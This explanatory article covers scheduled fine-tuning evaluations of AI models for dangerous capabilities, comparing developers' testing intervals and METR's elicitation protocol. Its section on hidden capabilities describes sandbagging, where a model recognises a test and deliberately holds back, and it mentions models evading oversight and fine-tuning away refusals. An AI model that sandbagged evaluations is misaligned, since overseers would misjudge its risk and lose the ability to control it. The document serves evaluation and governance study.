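# Periodic fine-tuning checks for dangerous capabilities in AI models, and their limits

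## What is a fine-tuning check-in, and what problem does it address?

A fine-tuning check-in is a scheduled test of an AI model for dangerous capabilities, in which evaluators first train the model a little further so that it performs as well as it can. Dangerous capabilities are those that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. "Check-in" is a descriptive label; developers speak of an evaluation interval or cadence. Some have promised to test at intervals measured in months, in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), or in both.

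Fine-tuning can reveal knowledge that prompting misses. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and freely available language model from Meta, on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model answered 70% correctly. They then applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to erase such knowledge, and the most successful lowered the score to 26%, roughly what guessing would give. Five techniques for finding prompts to recover the knowledge raised the score to 28% at best, so an evaluator who used only those techniques would have reported that the knowledge was gone. When the team altered the model's internals instead, the best of six techniques returned the score to 66%. Fine-tuning was especially effective, recovering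 over 30 percentage points against every unlearning method that left the model generally usable, in runs of no more than 16 training steps on 128 examples or fewer.

The case is artificial because the researchers suppressed the knowledge themselves, and they tested only one family of models. They also fine-tuned on biology papers, so part of the gain could be relearning. Yet a single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, which is hard to explain as teaching the subject from scratch.

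### What hangs on the results

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that enables severe harm, not how it tends to behave in ordinary use. Not every impressive skill is dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone who has no centrifuges.

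Evaluators can rarely test the harm itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, breaks the work into four steps. The developer specifies a measure of risk, builds a safer stand-in task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, gets the model to do that task as well as possible, and extrapolates from the score to the original risk. In biology, the stand-in is often a set of questions about faults in laboratory protocols. The third step is called capability elicitation, and it can involve prompts, tools such as a web browser, or fine-tuning. If the elicitation is weak, the developer extrapolates from a score that is too low.

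Developers use such numbers when deciding whether to release a model and how well to guard it. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an if-then rule under which it would neither deploy a model that showed certain dangerous capabilities nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards were in place. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, it committed to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy (version 3.4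 took effect in July 2026), but the 2025 definitions are still useful. By March 2025 twelve companies had published policies on evaluating their models for severe risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to test for dangerous capabilities before deciding whether to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Publishing them would let anyone run or modify the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattack, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions did not reach "High", OpenAI's name for the relevant threshold.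 This finding contributed to the decision to release the weights.

A low score supports such a decision only if the evaluators have good grounds to think the model could not have done better, and this condition is hard to meet. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests in general were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

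*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

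A capability is *hidden* from someone when a prompt that brings it out exists but they do not know that prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but known to the developer, or hidden from the developer until a user happens on the right wording.

Under these definitions, a single good prompt can show that a model has a capability, but to show that the model lacks it, evaluators would have to try every reasonable prompt. Che and colleagues point out that there are vastly more possible strings of twenty tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than particles in the known universe. Testing by prompts alone therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

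Greenblatt and colleagues define whether a model has an ability by whether prompts can bring it out. They acknowledge that this leaves out abilities that no reasonable prompt would reach but a little fine-tuning would. The Llama model's suppressed biology ability may be an example, since nobody in the experiment found a prompt that worked. Whether the difference matters depends on who will have access, because someone who holds the weights can use such an ability but someone who can only type prompts cannot. An evaluator who fine-tunes will find both these abilities and the ones prompts can reach, and may not be able to tell them apart.

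### Why a capability stays hidden

The cause is often just a poor prompt or a fault in the test. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated. When a model uses tools on a long task, the software around it adds more ways to fail. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, notes that the software may accidentally cut off part of the task instructions, or the model may submit its answer unchecked with plenty of its allowance left. METR calls these failures "spurious" because a small amount of training data or a software fix removes them, and they reveal little about underlying ability. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

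Developers deliberately hide some of a model's capabilities by training it to refuse harmful requests, so a test made up of such requests measures its willingness to help rather than its ability. OpenAI's published gpt-oss model scores about 0% on the company's open-ended questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release, because it always refuses. Experts score about 20%. After Wallace and colleagues trained the model to comply and trained it further in biology, it scored above the experts. They used OpenAI's strongest training methods to imitate an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and they attribute the biology gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater capability. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused, their fine-tuning produced almost no improvement. To keep refusals from affecting the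 results, evaluators often test a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is the most troublesome cause. Greenblatt and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A developer could train a model to look weak in front of auditors, much as Volkswagen concealed its cars' emissions, or a sufficiently capable model with its own aims could recognise a test and hold back. According to Redwood Research, using a helpful-only model may not be enough to prevent this. Helpful-only training probably removes an aversion to harmful tasks because the aversion shows up in many places during that training. But sandbagging could be confined to the few tasks that matter most, in which case general training might never affect it and evaluators would have to fine-tune on the dangerous skill itself. Researchers know of few natural examples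 of hidden capabilities, so Greenblatt and colleagues built artificial ones that are unlocked by a password.

### How fine-tuning brings a capability out

When evaluators rely on prompting, they leave the model's weights unchanged and search for the input that produces its best work. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model does good work with an ordinary prompt, and evaluators no longer need to find the right wording. There are two main ways to fine-tune a model for this purpose.

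Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of tasks paired with good answers. The training procedure shows the model an example, measures the probability the model assigns to the good answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. After some repetitions, the model imitates the examples, ideally on new tasks as well. The method requires someone who can produce good answers.

Reinforcement learning needs only a person or program that can recognise good answers. The model makes its own attempts, the grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. For instance, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests by rewarding answers that complied. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks. The method works only if the model already produces a good attempt from time to time, because otherwise there is nothing to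 reward.

Neither method clearly separates drawing out an ability from teaching one. A large enough fine-tuning run can give a model new skills. In that case, a high score shows what a well-funded attacker could build from the model rather than what the model could already do.

### Measuring growth between tests

A developer who wants to test at intervals has to choose how to measure those intervals. One option is raw training compute, but better algorithms can achieve the same performance with less of it. Effective compute corrects for this by also counting algorithmic improvements. If a new training run uses twice the compute of the last one, and better algorithms get twice as much out of each unit, effective compute has quadrupled. Anthropic defined a *K*-fold increase in effective compute to mean that the new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with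 *K* times its training compute. The company called measuring effective compute an open research question.

A model can become more capable between tests, so an alarm set at the capability threshold could go off too late. Developers therefore set the alarm lower, and the gap between that level and the threshold is the safety buffer. The buffer must be wide enough to cover both the capability that the evaluators' elicitation missed and any that the model gains before the next test. If these add up to more than the buffer, a model can pass one test and cross the threshold before the next. There is no agreed scale for measuring either quantity, so the width of a buffer is largely a matter of judgement.

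### Two roles of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning has two easily confused roles in these schemes. Evaluators use it during a check to bring out what the model can do. It is also one of the things that make a model more capable between checks, along with better prompts, tools and agent software (programs that let a model carry out long tasks). Such improvements made after the main training run are collectively called post-training enhancements.

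Both roles appear in Anthropic's 2025 policy. Evaluators had to perform at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals. Separately, the policy called for a new comprehensive assessment once "six months' worth of finetuning" and other elicitation methods had accumulated. This rule is a calendar trigger, and the policy also had a compute trigger, based on effective compute. The policy included the calendar trigger because effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, describes a model just after its main training and does not reflect later gains. Anthropic explained that it counted these gains in calendar time because it had no metric that would estimate their effect more precisely.

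The two roles also affect each other. If evaluators fine-tune and test a model in January and researchers publish a better method in May, repeating the test in July may give a higher score even though nobody has changed the model's weights. Redwood Research therefore recommends that developers rerun their evaluations as post-training methods and agent software improve.

### Checks during training and checks on a finished model

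Scheduled checks can apply to a model that is still in training or to a finished one. During the main training run, the weights keep changing and compute accumulates, so checks can be triggered by the amount of compute used. Evaluators test a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved at one point in its training. If the result is alarming, the developer can halt the run before the more capable model exists. Anthropic's 2025 policy provided for such a pause if a model in training became as capable as one that already needed stronger security, and that security was not yet in place.

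The compute used to train a model is fixed once training ends, so a rule that triggers tests at compute thresholds will not require another one until the developer trains a larger model. The old model is retested only if a schedule requires it or the developer chooses to do so. A bad result at that stage calls for different remedies, such as tighter monitoring, blocking responses or withdrawing the model from service.

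These remedies work only if the developer still controls the weights. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss once, before release, because a developer cannot meaningfully intervene after publishing the weights. After release, anyone's improvements in fine-tuning can add to the model's capabilities. A later check could discover the danger, but OpenAI could not recall the copies.

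## Who has promised scheduled checks, and how often?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a safety policy that included an interval for dangerous-capability testing, and each later removed it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised tests every three months. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024 and dropped it in 2026. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a three-month interval as a goal. Later versions (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025, 2026) tie testing to new models and gains in capability instead of a fixed interval.

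OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for checks when compute increased by a set amount, but not at regular time intervals. The 2025 version calls for neither. Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lets each developer choose when to run interim tests but asks for updated reports on the most capable models at least every six months.

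| Document | Date | Compute trigger | Calendar trigger | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Every 4x in effective compute | Every 3 months | Replaced October 2024 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (beta) | December 2023 | Every increase of more than 2x in effective compute | None | Replaced April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0 | May 2024 | Aim: every 6x in effective compute | Aim: every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | Replaced February 2025 |
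| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 4x or more in effective compute | 6 months of accumulated improvements | Replaced February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (version 2) | April 2025 | None | None | Replaced the 2023 framework |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Developer's choice | Developer's choice for interim tests; updated reports at least every 6 months for the most capable models | Voluntary |
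| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | September 2025 | None | None | Replaced April 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | April 2026 | None | None | In force |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | None | Reports every 3 to 6 months; no interval for tests | In force |

METR found provisions on evaluation frequency in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. It counted any concrete timeline for when or how often to test, such as before deployment, during training or after deployment, so a company can be among the nine without committing to a set number of months between tests.

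### Anthropic's three-month rule

In 2023 Anthropic said it would evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even if this came in the middle of a training run. It would also evaluate them every three months, whether or not it had trained anything larger, "to monitor fine-tuning/tooling/etc improvements". Anthropic explained that a model could cross a capability threshold between tests because developers train models in discrete sizes, evaluating one in the middle of training takes effort, and a serious evaluation is slow, since it will probably require fine-tuning. The schedule was meant to limit how far past the threshold a model could get before it was tested again.

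Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute, larger than the 4x interval between checks, so that training could safely continue during evaluations. A model fell into the more dangerous class if it already had the relevant capabilities, or if post-training techniques such as fine-tuning, tools and better prompts could bring them out for less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic noted that fine-tuning could almost certainly remove a model's refusal training for less than that, so a model's refusals would not affect its class.

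A model tested partway through training may look weaker than it will eventually be, because it has not yet been through the later stages of fine-tuning, some of which are slow or expensive. Anthropic committed to doing some fine-tuning before these tests and relied on the buffer to cover the rest. It thought more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute.

The policy also covered cases where a later check contradicted an earlier one. If Anthropic found that evaluators had failed to bring out a deployed model's full capabilities, and that the model could reach the alarm level, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks among existing uses. It expected that the buffer would usually make full withdrawal unnecessary.

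### The evaluations that finished three days late

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance when it replaced this policy in October 2024. That month's entry on its public page of policy updates lists a small number of shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). The most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month interval ended. According to the company, the delay gave its teams time to refine their elicitation and made the evaluations better.

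Three days make little difference to safety, but the episode shows that the rule was hard to apply. It did not make clear whether a round of tests had to start or finish within the three months, and Anthropic conceded that the definition of the interval was ambiguous. Evaluators who do not know how long a thorough test will take can easily miss a deadline for finishing it, and the simplest way to meet the deadline is to do less elicitation.

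The other shortfalls were more directly related to whether the results were right. Some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, in which evaluators count the best of the model's several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In one domain, Anthropic had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the 6x buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. The company judged that none of the shortfalls had created more than minimal risk.

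According to the entry, the risk that poor elicitation had led to substantial underestimation was low. Soon afterwards, an Anthropic employee who had worked on the new policy wrote in a public discussion that the under-elicitation had been significant, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have taken them across. His claim is narrower than the entry's, and it holds only while models remain far from the thresholds.

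### Why the interval became six months

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it lengthened the interval because the three-month cadence had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over more comprehensive testing and better methods. It gave much the same reason in the entry on the late evaluations, writing that it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

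This argument is plausible, though it comes from the organisation whose workload the change reduced. The same people run the tests and develop the methods, and a weak test every three months may miss a capability that a strong test every six months would find. The argument is stronger when models are far from the thresholds, because little is likely to go wrong in the extra three months. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much more capability a model might gain in six months than in three.

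In the new version, Anthropic also replaced the 1% elicitation budget and the 6x buffer with two general requirements. Evaluators should match the effort expected of potential adversaries, and they should estimate informally how further training and research would affect a model's capabilities. The company had found that specific methods could become outdated as research advanced. It dropped the buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how wide one should be.

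Together, these changes weakened the schedule more than the move from three months to six would suggest. Whether a testing interval is safe depends on the size of the buffer, and Anthropic stopped quantifying the buffer in the same revision that doubled the calendar interval. It acknowledged part of the problem on its updates page, writing that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

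Anthropic kept the six-month rule in version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025. It still counted improvements "in calendar time, since we do not yet have a metric" for them, so six months stood in for a direct measure of progress.

Some provisions allowed for judgement where the numerical rules might prove inadequate. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment at any time. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. Evaluators also had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would improve test results before the next round. Anthropic expected these forecasts to be rough but said it would try to make them reliable enough to use in judging risk.

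### The dispute over "routinely"

Version 2.0 also split testing into two stages. Anthropic would "routinely" do a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. A model qualified if it showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. Only models that qualified needed comprehensive testing.

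The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected to the word "routinely" and called the new wording weaker than the original rule. The author read the policy as a promise to check from time to time whether six months had passed, and argued that Anthropic should instead commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The author was content with that interval for now, but thought it would become uncomfortable once models were closer to being dangerous and progress was faster. The author thought it would then be better to test the final version of each model before release, although this would cost more, delay releases and tempt companies to rush.

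The Anthropic employee replied that the criticism contradicted itself. He read the policy as already saying that a comprehensive assessment would happen at least every six months, which was what the author wanted it to say.

Another participant thought the change was meant to set when an evaluation starts. The old rule had implied that each round must finish within three months of the last, which was awkward when nobody knew how long the tests would take, and had presumably led to the late evaluations. This participant found the new approach reasonable but said it did not support the employee's claim of an assessment at least every six months. The critic agreed that Anthropic surely intended to wait no longer than six months. His remaining complaint was that loose wording made it harder to state what the company had promised and to compare that with other companies' promises.

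The critic was right about the wording. The policy set no deadline for the preliminary assessment and said only that comprehensive testing and the decision based on it should "ideally" be complete within about a month of a model's meeting the description. If Anthropic acted promptly and took the full month, roughly seven months could pass between finished assessments, and the word "ideally" allowed for longer.

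The gap probably made little practical difference for the calendar trigger, because nobody needs a test to know that six months have passed. It mattered more for the compute trigger, because someone has to run the automated tests to discover a fourfold gain. If the timing of those tests is unspecified, the timing of everything that depends on them is too.

### From scheduled tests to scheduled reports

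Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, from July 2026, contains neither the fourfold rule nor the six-month rule for testing. The company now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these reports overlap with the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models, but also assess the overall level of risk.

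Anthropic's policy sets an interval for reports, but it does not require the company to repeat its evaluations for each one, and it sets no maximum age for the results. Each report must describe the evaluations of every model it covers, along with other evidence about the model's capabilities and behaviour. The policy also drops the 2025 version's minimum of basic fine-tuning. A report could therefore appear on time but rely on tests from several months earlier, though Anthropic may well test more often than the policy requires.

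The reports still serve partly as scheduled checks. Each one must cover every model in public use on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication, so an older model is reviewed even if the company has not changed it. The authors must give reasons for their view of its present risk, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the report. If a new elicitation method had cast doubt on the old test results, this review would be a natural time to notice.

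Certain events between reports require Anthropic to produce a separate analysis. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. Another is Anthropic determining that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed, either by acting against its developers' intentions or by automating research. In the second case, Anthropic has 30 days from the determination to publish, so the deadline depends on how soon the company assesses the model, much as the six-month rule depended on a "routine" check.

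Anthropic had begun to lose confidence in its tests' ability to rule out dangerous capabilities. One threshold in the 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The promise does not set a schedule for these reports.

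Under its current policy, Anthropic will also commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it has followed its main procedural commitments. In 2024 the public learned of the late evaluations because the company disclosed them. An outside reviewer could now catch a late Risk Report, but the policy sets no testing interval for the reviewer to check.

### Google DeepMind's move from numbers to events

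Google DeepMind adopted a similar scheme eight months after Anthropic but worded it more cautiously. It was "aiming" to evaluate its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, and it hoped to implement the framework by early 2025. The company roughly estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponded to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large.

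The framework defined Critical Capability Levels, Google DeepMind's name for capability thresholds, and "early warning evaluations" meant to detect that a model was approaching one. Google DeepMind would design these evaluations so that it was confident a model would trigger them before coming within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the threshold. This buffer was the same size as the interval between evaluations, whereas Anthropic had left a margin between the two. "Three months of fine-tuning progress" sounds like an amount of improvement, but the company gave no way to measure that, so in practice it would presumably have had to count months.

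By version 3.0, in September 2025, Google DeepMind had removed both numbers. The company said it would carry out a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It would assess later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better, until it retired the model or deployed a more capable one. To detect such changes, it would run general capability tests, for example when a round of training finished. It kept the early warning evaluations, with an alarm set to go off if a model might reach a threshold before the next assessment. The company said it might test more often or move the alarm if rapid progress made the buffer inadequate.

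Version 3.1, from April 2026, is more detailed and in one respect narrower. It requires a full assessment of a new frontier model before its first external deployment, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version of the model needs a full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance, and Google DeepMind also believes that the gain could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition is new, since version 3.0 gave that concern only as the reason for reassessing improved models.

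Whenever a round of post-training finishes, staff check various checkpoints for capability gains. They consider the model's origin, size and scores on general benchmarks, and may run a lighter form of the early warning evaluations. Tying checks to the company's own work on its models is an advantage if new training is the main source of new capability.

Google DeepMind's framework is less clear about what would prompt a new test of a model that the company has not changed but that outsiders have found better ways to use. The framework provides for monitoring after release, and evaluators try to anticipate better agent software when they first test a model. But the rule for reassessment applies to new versions, not unchanged models. The 2024 aim of testing every three months would have covered this case. Google DeepMind does promise "periodic" assessments of the risk that models able to evade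 basic oversight could undermine human control, but it does not specify how often. Its firmest commitment to a review schedule is now to review the framework itself at least once a year.

### OpenAI and the European Union

OpenAI's 2023 framework set the shortest compute interval of the three companies. OpenAI said it would run its evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. It would test base models and versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, without safeguards. This came close to a fine-tuning check on a compute schedule. The framework did not require a new test merely because time had passed, although a company that took "any non-trivial change" seriously would have had to check often.

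The version that OpenAI published in April 2025 does not include the doubling rule. Its listed occasions for testing include the planned external release of a frontier model, an update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and a significant change in how the company makes an existing model available, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it or publishing its weights. This last occasion covers the risk that wider access lets other people make a model more dangerous through further training. But it arises only when OpenAI changes the terms of access, so better methods developed elsewhere would not by themselves require a new test.

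Governments have begun to make voluntary policies of this kind mandatory. According to Anthropic, laws in California and New York and the EU's codes of practice have started to require developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Requiring a framework does not by itself determine how often developers must test their models.

The EU code goes further than most on timing. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to fully assess the most serious risks before they put a model on the market. They must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at "trigger points" that they define and justify in advance. A trigger point can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, or the tools the model can use. A developer could therefore satisfy this part of the code with Anthropic's old rule of 4x or three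 months, but it could also choose triggers that aren't based on time.

Signatories agree to send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. Exceptions apply, for instance, if the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. If better elicitation can reveal new abilities in a model whose weights are the same, a developer may need to run another test to know whether it can use the second exception.

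## What do evaluators do at a check-in?

Developers who promise to test every few months still choose most of the method themselves. The most detailed public procedure comes from METR, which in 2024 published guidelines for capability elicitation and an example protocol for a complete evaluation. Both deal with autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks on a computer without human help, but METR considers much of the elicitation advice useful for other dangers too. Both were early drafts, and METR had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them when it published them.

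### Choosing the version to test

Evaluators first choose a checkpoint. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends testing the model that the developer will release or one very similar, with the main fine-tuning already done. Some developers are trying to test a nearby checkpoint instead and use automated measurements to check that later training has not changed the model too much. These techniques are not yet reliable, so developers make cautious assumptions about what the later training might add. If several fine-tuned versions exist, METR advises using the one that performs best.

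The timing of a check depends on the danger it tests for. Amateurs can misuse a model only once they have access to it, so a test for that risk can wait until shortly before release. Tests for autonomy have to come earlier, because a model that takes unexpected actions could do harm inside the company. Tests for skills that would be especially dangerous in the hands of sophisticated attackers also have to come earlier, because those attackers might steal the weights during training.

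The evaluators then need a version that does not refuse (a "helpful-only" model). According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers keep "low-refusal models" purely for assessment, because even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with basic fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts worded to defeat a model's safety training). Evaluators may also fine-tune this version to be better at the dangerous task, but they can test it without doing so.

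### Tests in the middle of a training run

A model partway through its main training has not yet had its later stages of fine-tuning, so evaluators have to fine-tune it briefly before its benchmark scores mean much. Performance may also rise unevenly with compute during a run, as Anthropic noted in its 2023 policy. Suppose a new model will use 16 times the compute of the last one tested, and the developer tests at every fourfold increase, which means at 4x and again at the end. If the model's skill at a dangerous task stays flat until 10x and then climbs steeply, the first test will not detect the climb. Anthropic considered making the tasks easier to allow for an unfinished model, and thought that at higher levels of danger it might fully fine-tune the model even for mid-run tests. Full fine-tuning would make up for the missing stages, but it could not show what the rest of the run will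 add.

Some developers also track indicators throughout training that take fewer resources to measure. One is perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts the next token, which they can calculate on scientific or technical text before ordinary benchmarks give useful results. A sharp departure from the pattern of earlier models is a reason to test more thoroughly. Unexpectedly weak performance can be too, because the test may be faulty or the model may be holding back. The Forum's report describes predicting a model's final capabilities from early snapshots as challenging.

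### Practice tasks and test tasks

The evaluators divide their tasks into a development set, which they use to improve the model's performance, and a test set, which they use to measure it. If they tuned the model on the tasks used for the final score, they could not tell whether it had become better at the skill or only at those tasks. METR also suggests writing extra tasks for training.

In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 34), METR's Beth Barnes contrasted this procedure with an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a data set. She said METR thinks of an evaluation as a protocol in which evaluators remove spurious failures on the development set, then run the test set and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong.

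A model can also score too high because it has seen the answers. METR recommends keeping solutions out of the training data and writing tasks whose solutions are not on the public web. If evaluators suspect that a model has memorised a task, they should look for specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, before they exclude the task. A surprisingly high score is not enough, because a developer could then discard the results that ought to worry it.

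### Fine-tuning, tools and agent software

METR's minimum is basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. The model should also get the best available agent software, which should at least let it reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit into the text it can read at once. As a rough check, a new model should not be noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills such as following instructions.

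The evaluators then repeatedly run the model on the development tasks, identify the main causes of failure, and try to remove them by training or better software. They can stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and dealt with all the major types of failure that remain. They can also stop after dealing with the five most important causes, if fixing those only reveals new types of failure.

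### How much effort is enough?

Anthropic's 2023 limit of 1% of training cost would have allowed just under $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. A percentage is easy to check, but an attacker's budget doesn't depend on what the developer spent. For such a model, a group with $5 million could spend five times the limit, while a lone hacker could afford far less than the limit.

The Forum's report, like Anthropic's later policies, instead bases the required effort on realistic attackers. Evaluators estimate how much the relevant attackers would invest and which techniques they could obtain. A sophisticated group might remove the safety training by fine-tuning, whereas a weaker one would rely on common tools and known jailbreaks. This standard fits the danger better than a percentage does, but outsiders will find it harder to verify because the required effort depends on which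 attackers the developer has in mind.

METR considers elicitation adequate if a peer team could not rapidly and predictably raise the score on the test tasks. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They do not have to rule out that one of a hundred untried strategies would work, because nobody could promise that. METR suggests checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score.

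METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do this much elicitation within a month. Industry timetables are often shorter. According to the Frontier Model Forum, tests of specific dangerous skills take from a few days to a couple of weeks for models near a threshold, and longer if the first findings raise questions. METR's experience with OpenAI's o1 suggests that this can be too little time. In about ten days, METR could not clear up the model's spurious failures or confidently put an upper limit on its capabilities.

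### Running the tests and reading the transcripts

The same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators run each task several times. If they need to be 95% confident that a model is below some level, METR advises them to repeat the tests until the whole confidence interval is below that level, correcting statistically for having looked at the results along the way. If they stop sooner, they should treat the model as above the level. METR also sets a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task.

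An evaluator then reads the transcript of every run that fell short of the best score and records why it did. If the failure is spurious, the evaluators may fix it and run the task again, or count the run as a success. They leave real failures alone. METR uses the term "tradeoffs" for failures between these two kinds, where a fix for one task would hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may use up its allowance before it finishes, but telling it to hurry would make it careless on other tasks. Evaluators can either correct these failures during the test or try to solve the problem on the development set and accept the failures that remain.

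This sorting takes a lot of work, and mistakes can skew the final score. It will be too low if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a distinct failure, and too high if evaluators excuse a real weakness as a software fault. METR is more worried about evaluators who want a low score. If the score falls significantly after they exclude or repeat runs, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. It also looks for signs that the model has been fitted too closely to the development tasks, such as a much higher score on those tasks than on the test set, and for erratic results. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task may have been guessing, or the instructions may be ambiguous.

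### From a score to a decision

METR's protocol gives one way to combine the results into a single number. It sorts tasks into levels by the time a skilled person would need. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and each further level covers tasks four times as long. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get a total, *L*. They convert this into a time horizon in hours, *H*:

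*H* = 4^*L* / 60

Suppose an agent completes all the tasks at level 0, 94% at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and none above that. *L* is then 3.34, and *H* is about 1.7 hours. *H* is roughly the task length at which the agent's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones.

Before comparing the score with the alarm level, evaluators raise it to allow for improvements that others might make later. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it has to allow for whatever fine-tuning outsiders might do. METR did not recommend a full set of alarm levels, but it offered one very conservative starting point for the models of the time, a horizon of one hour, which the agent in the example would have reached. Below that level, METR thought a risk of catastrophe above 0.1% unlikely, even if the developer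 went on to increase effective compute fourfold.

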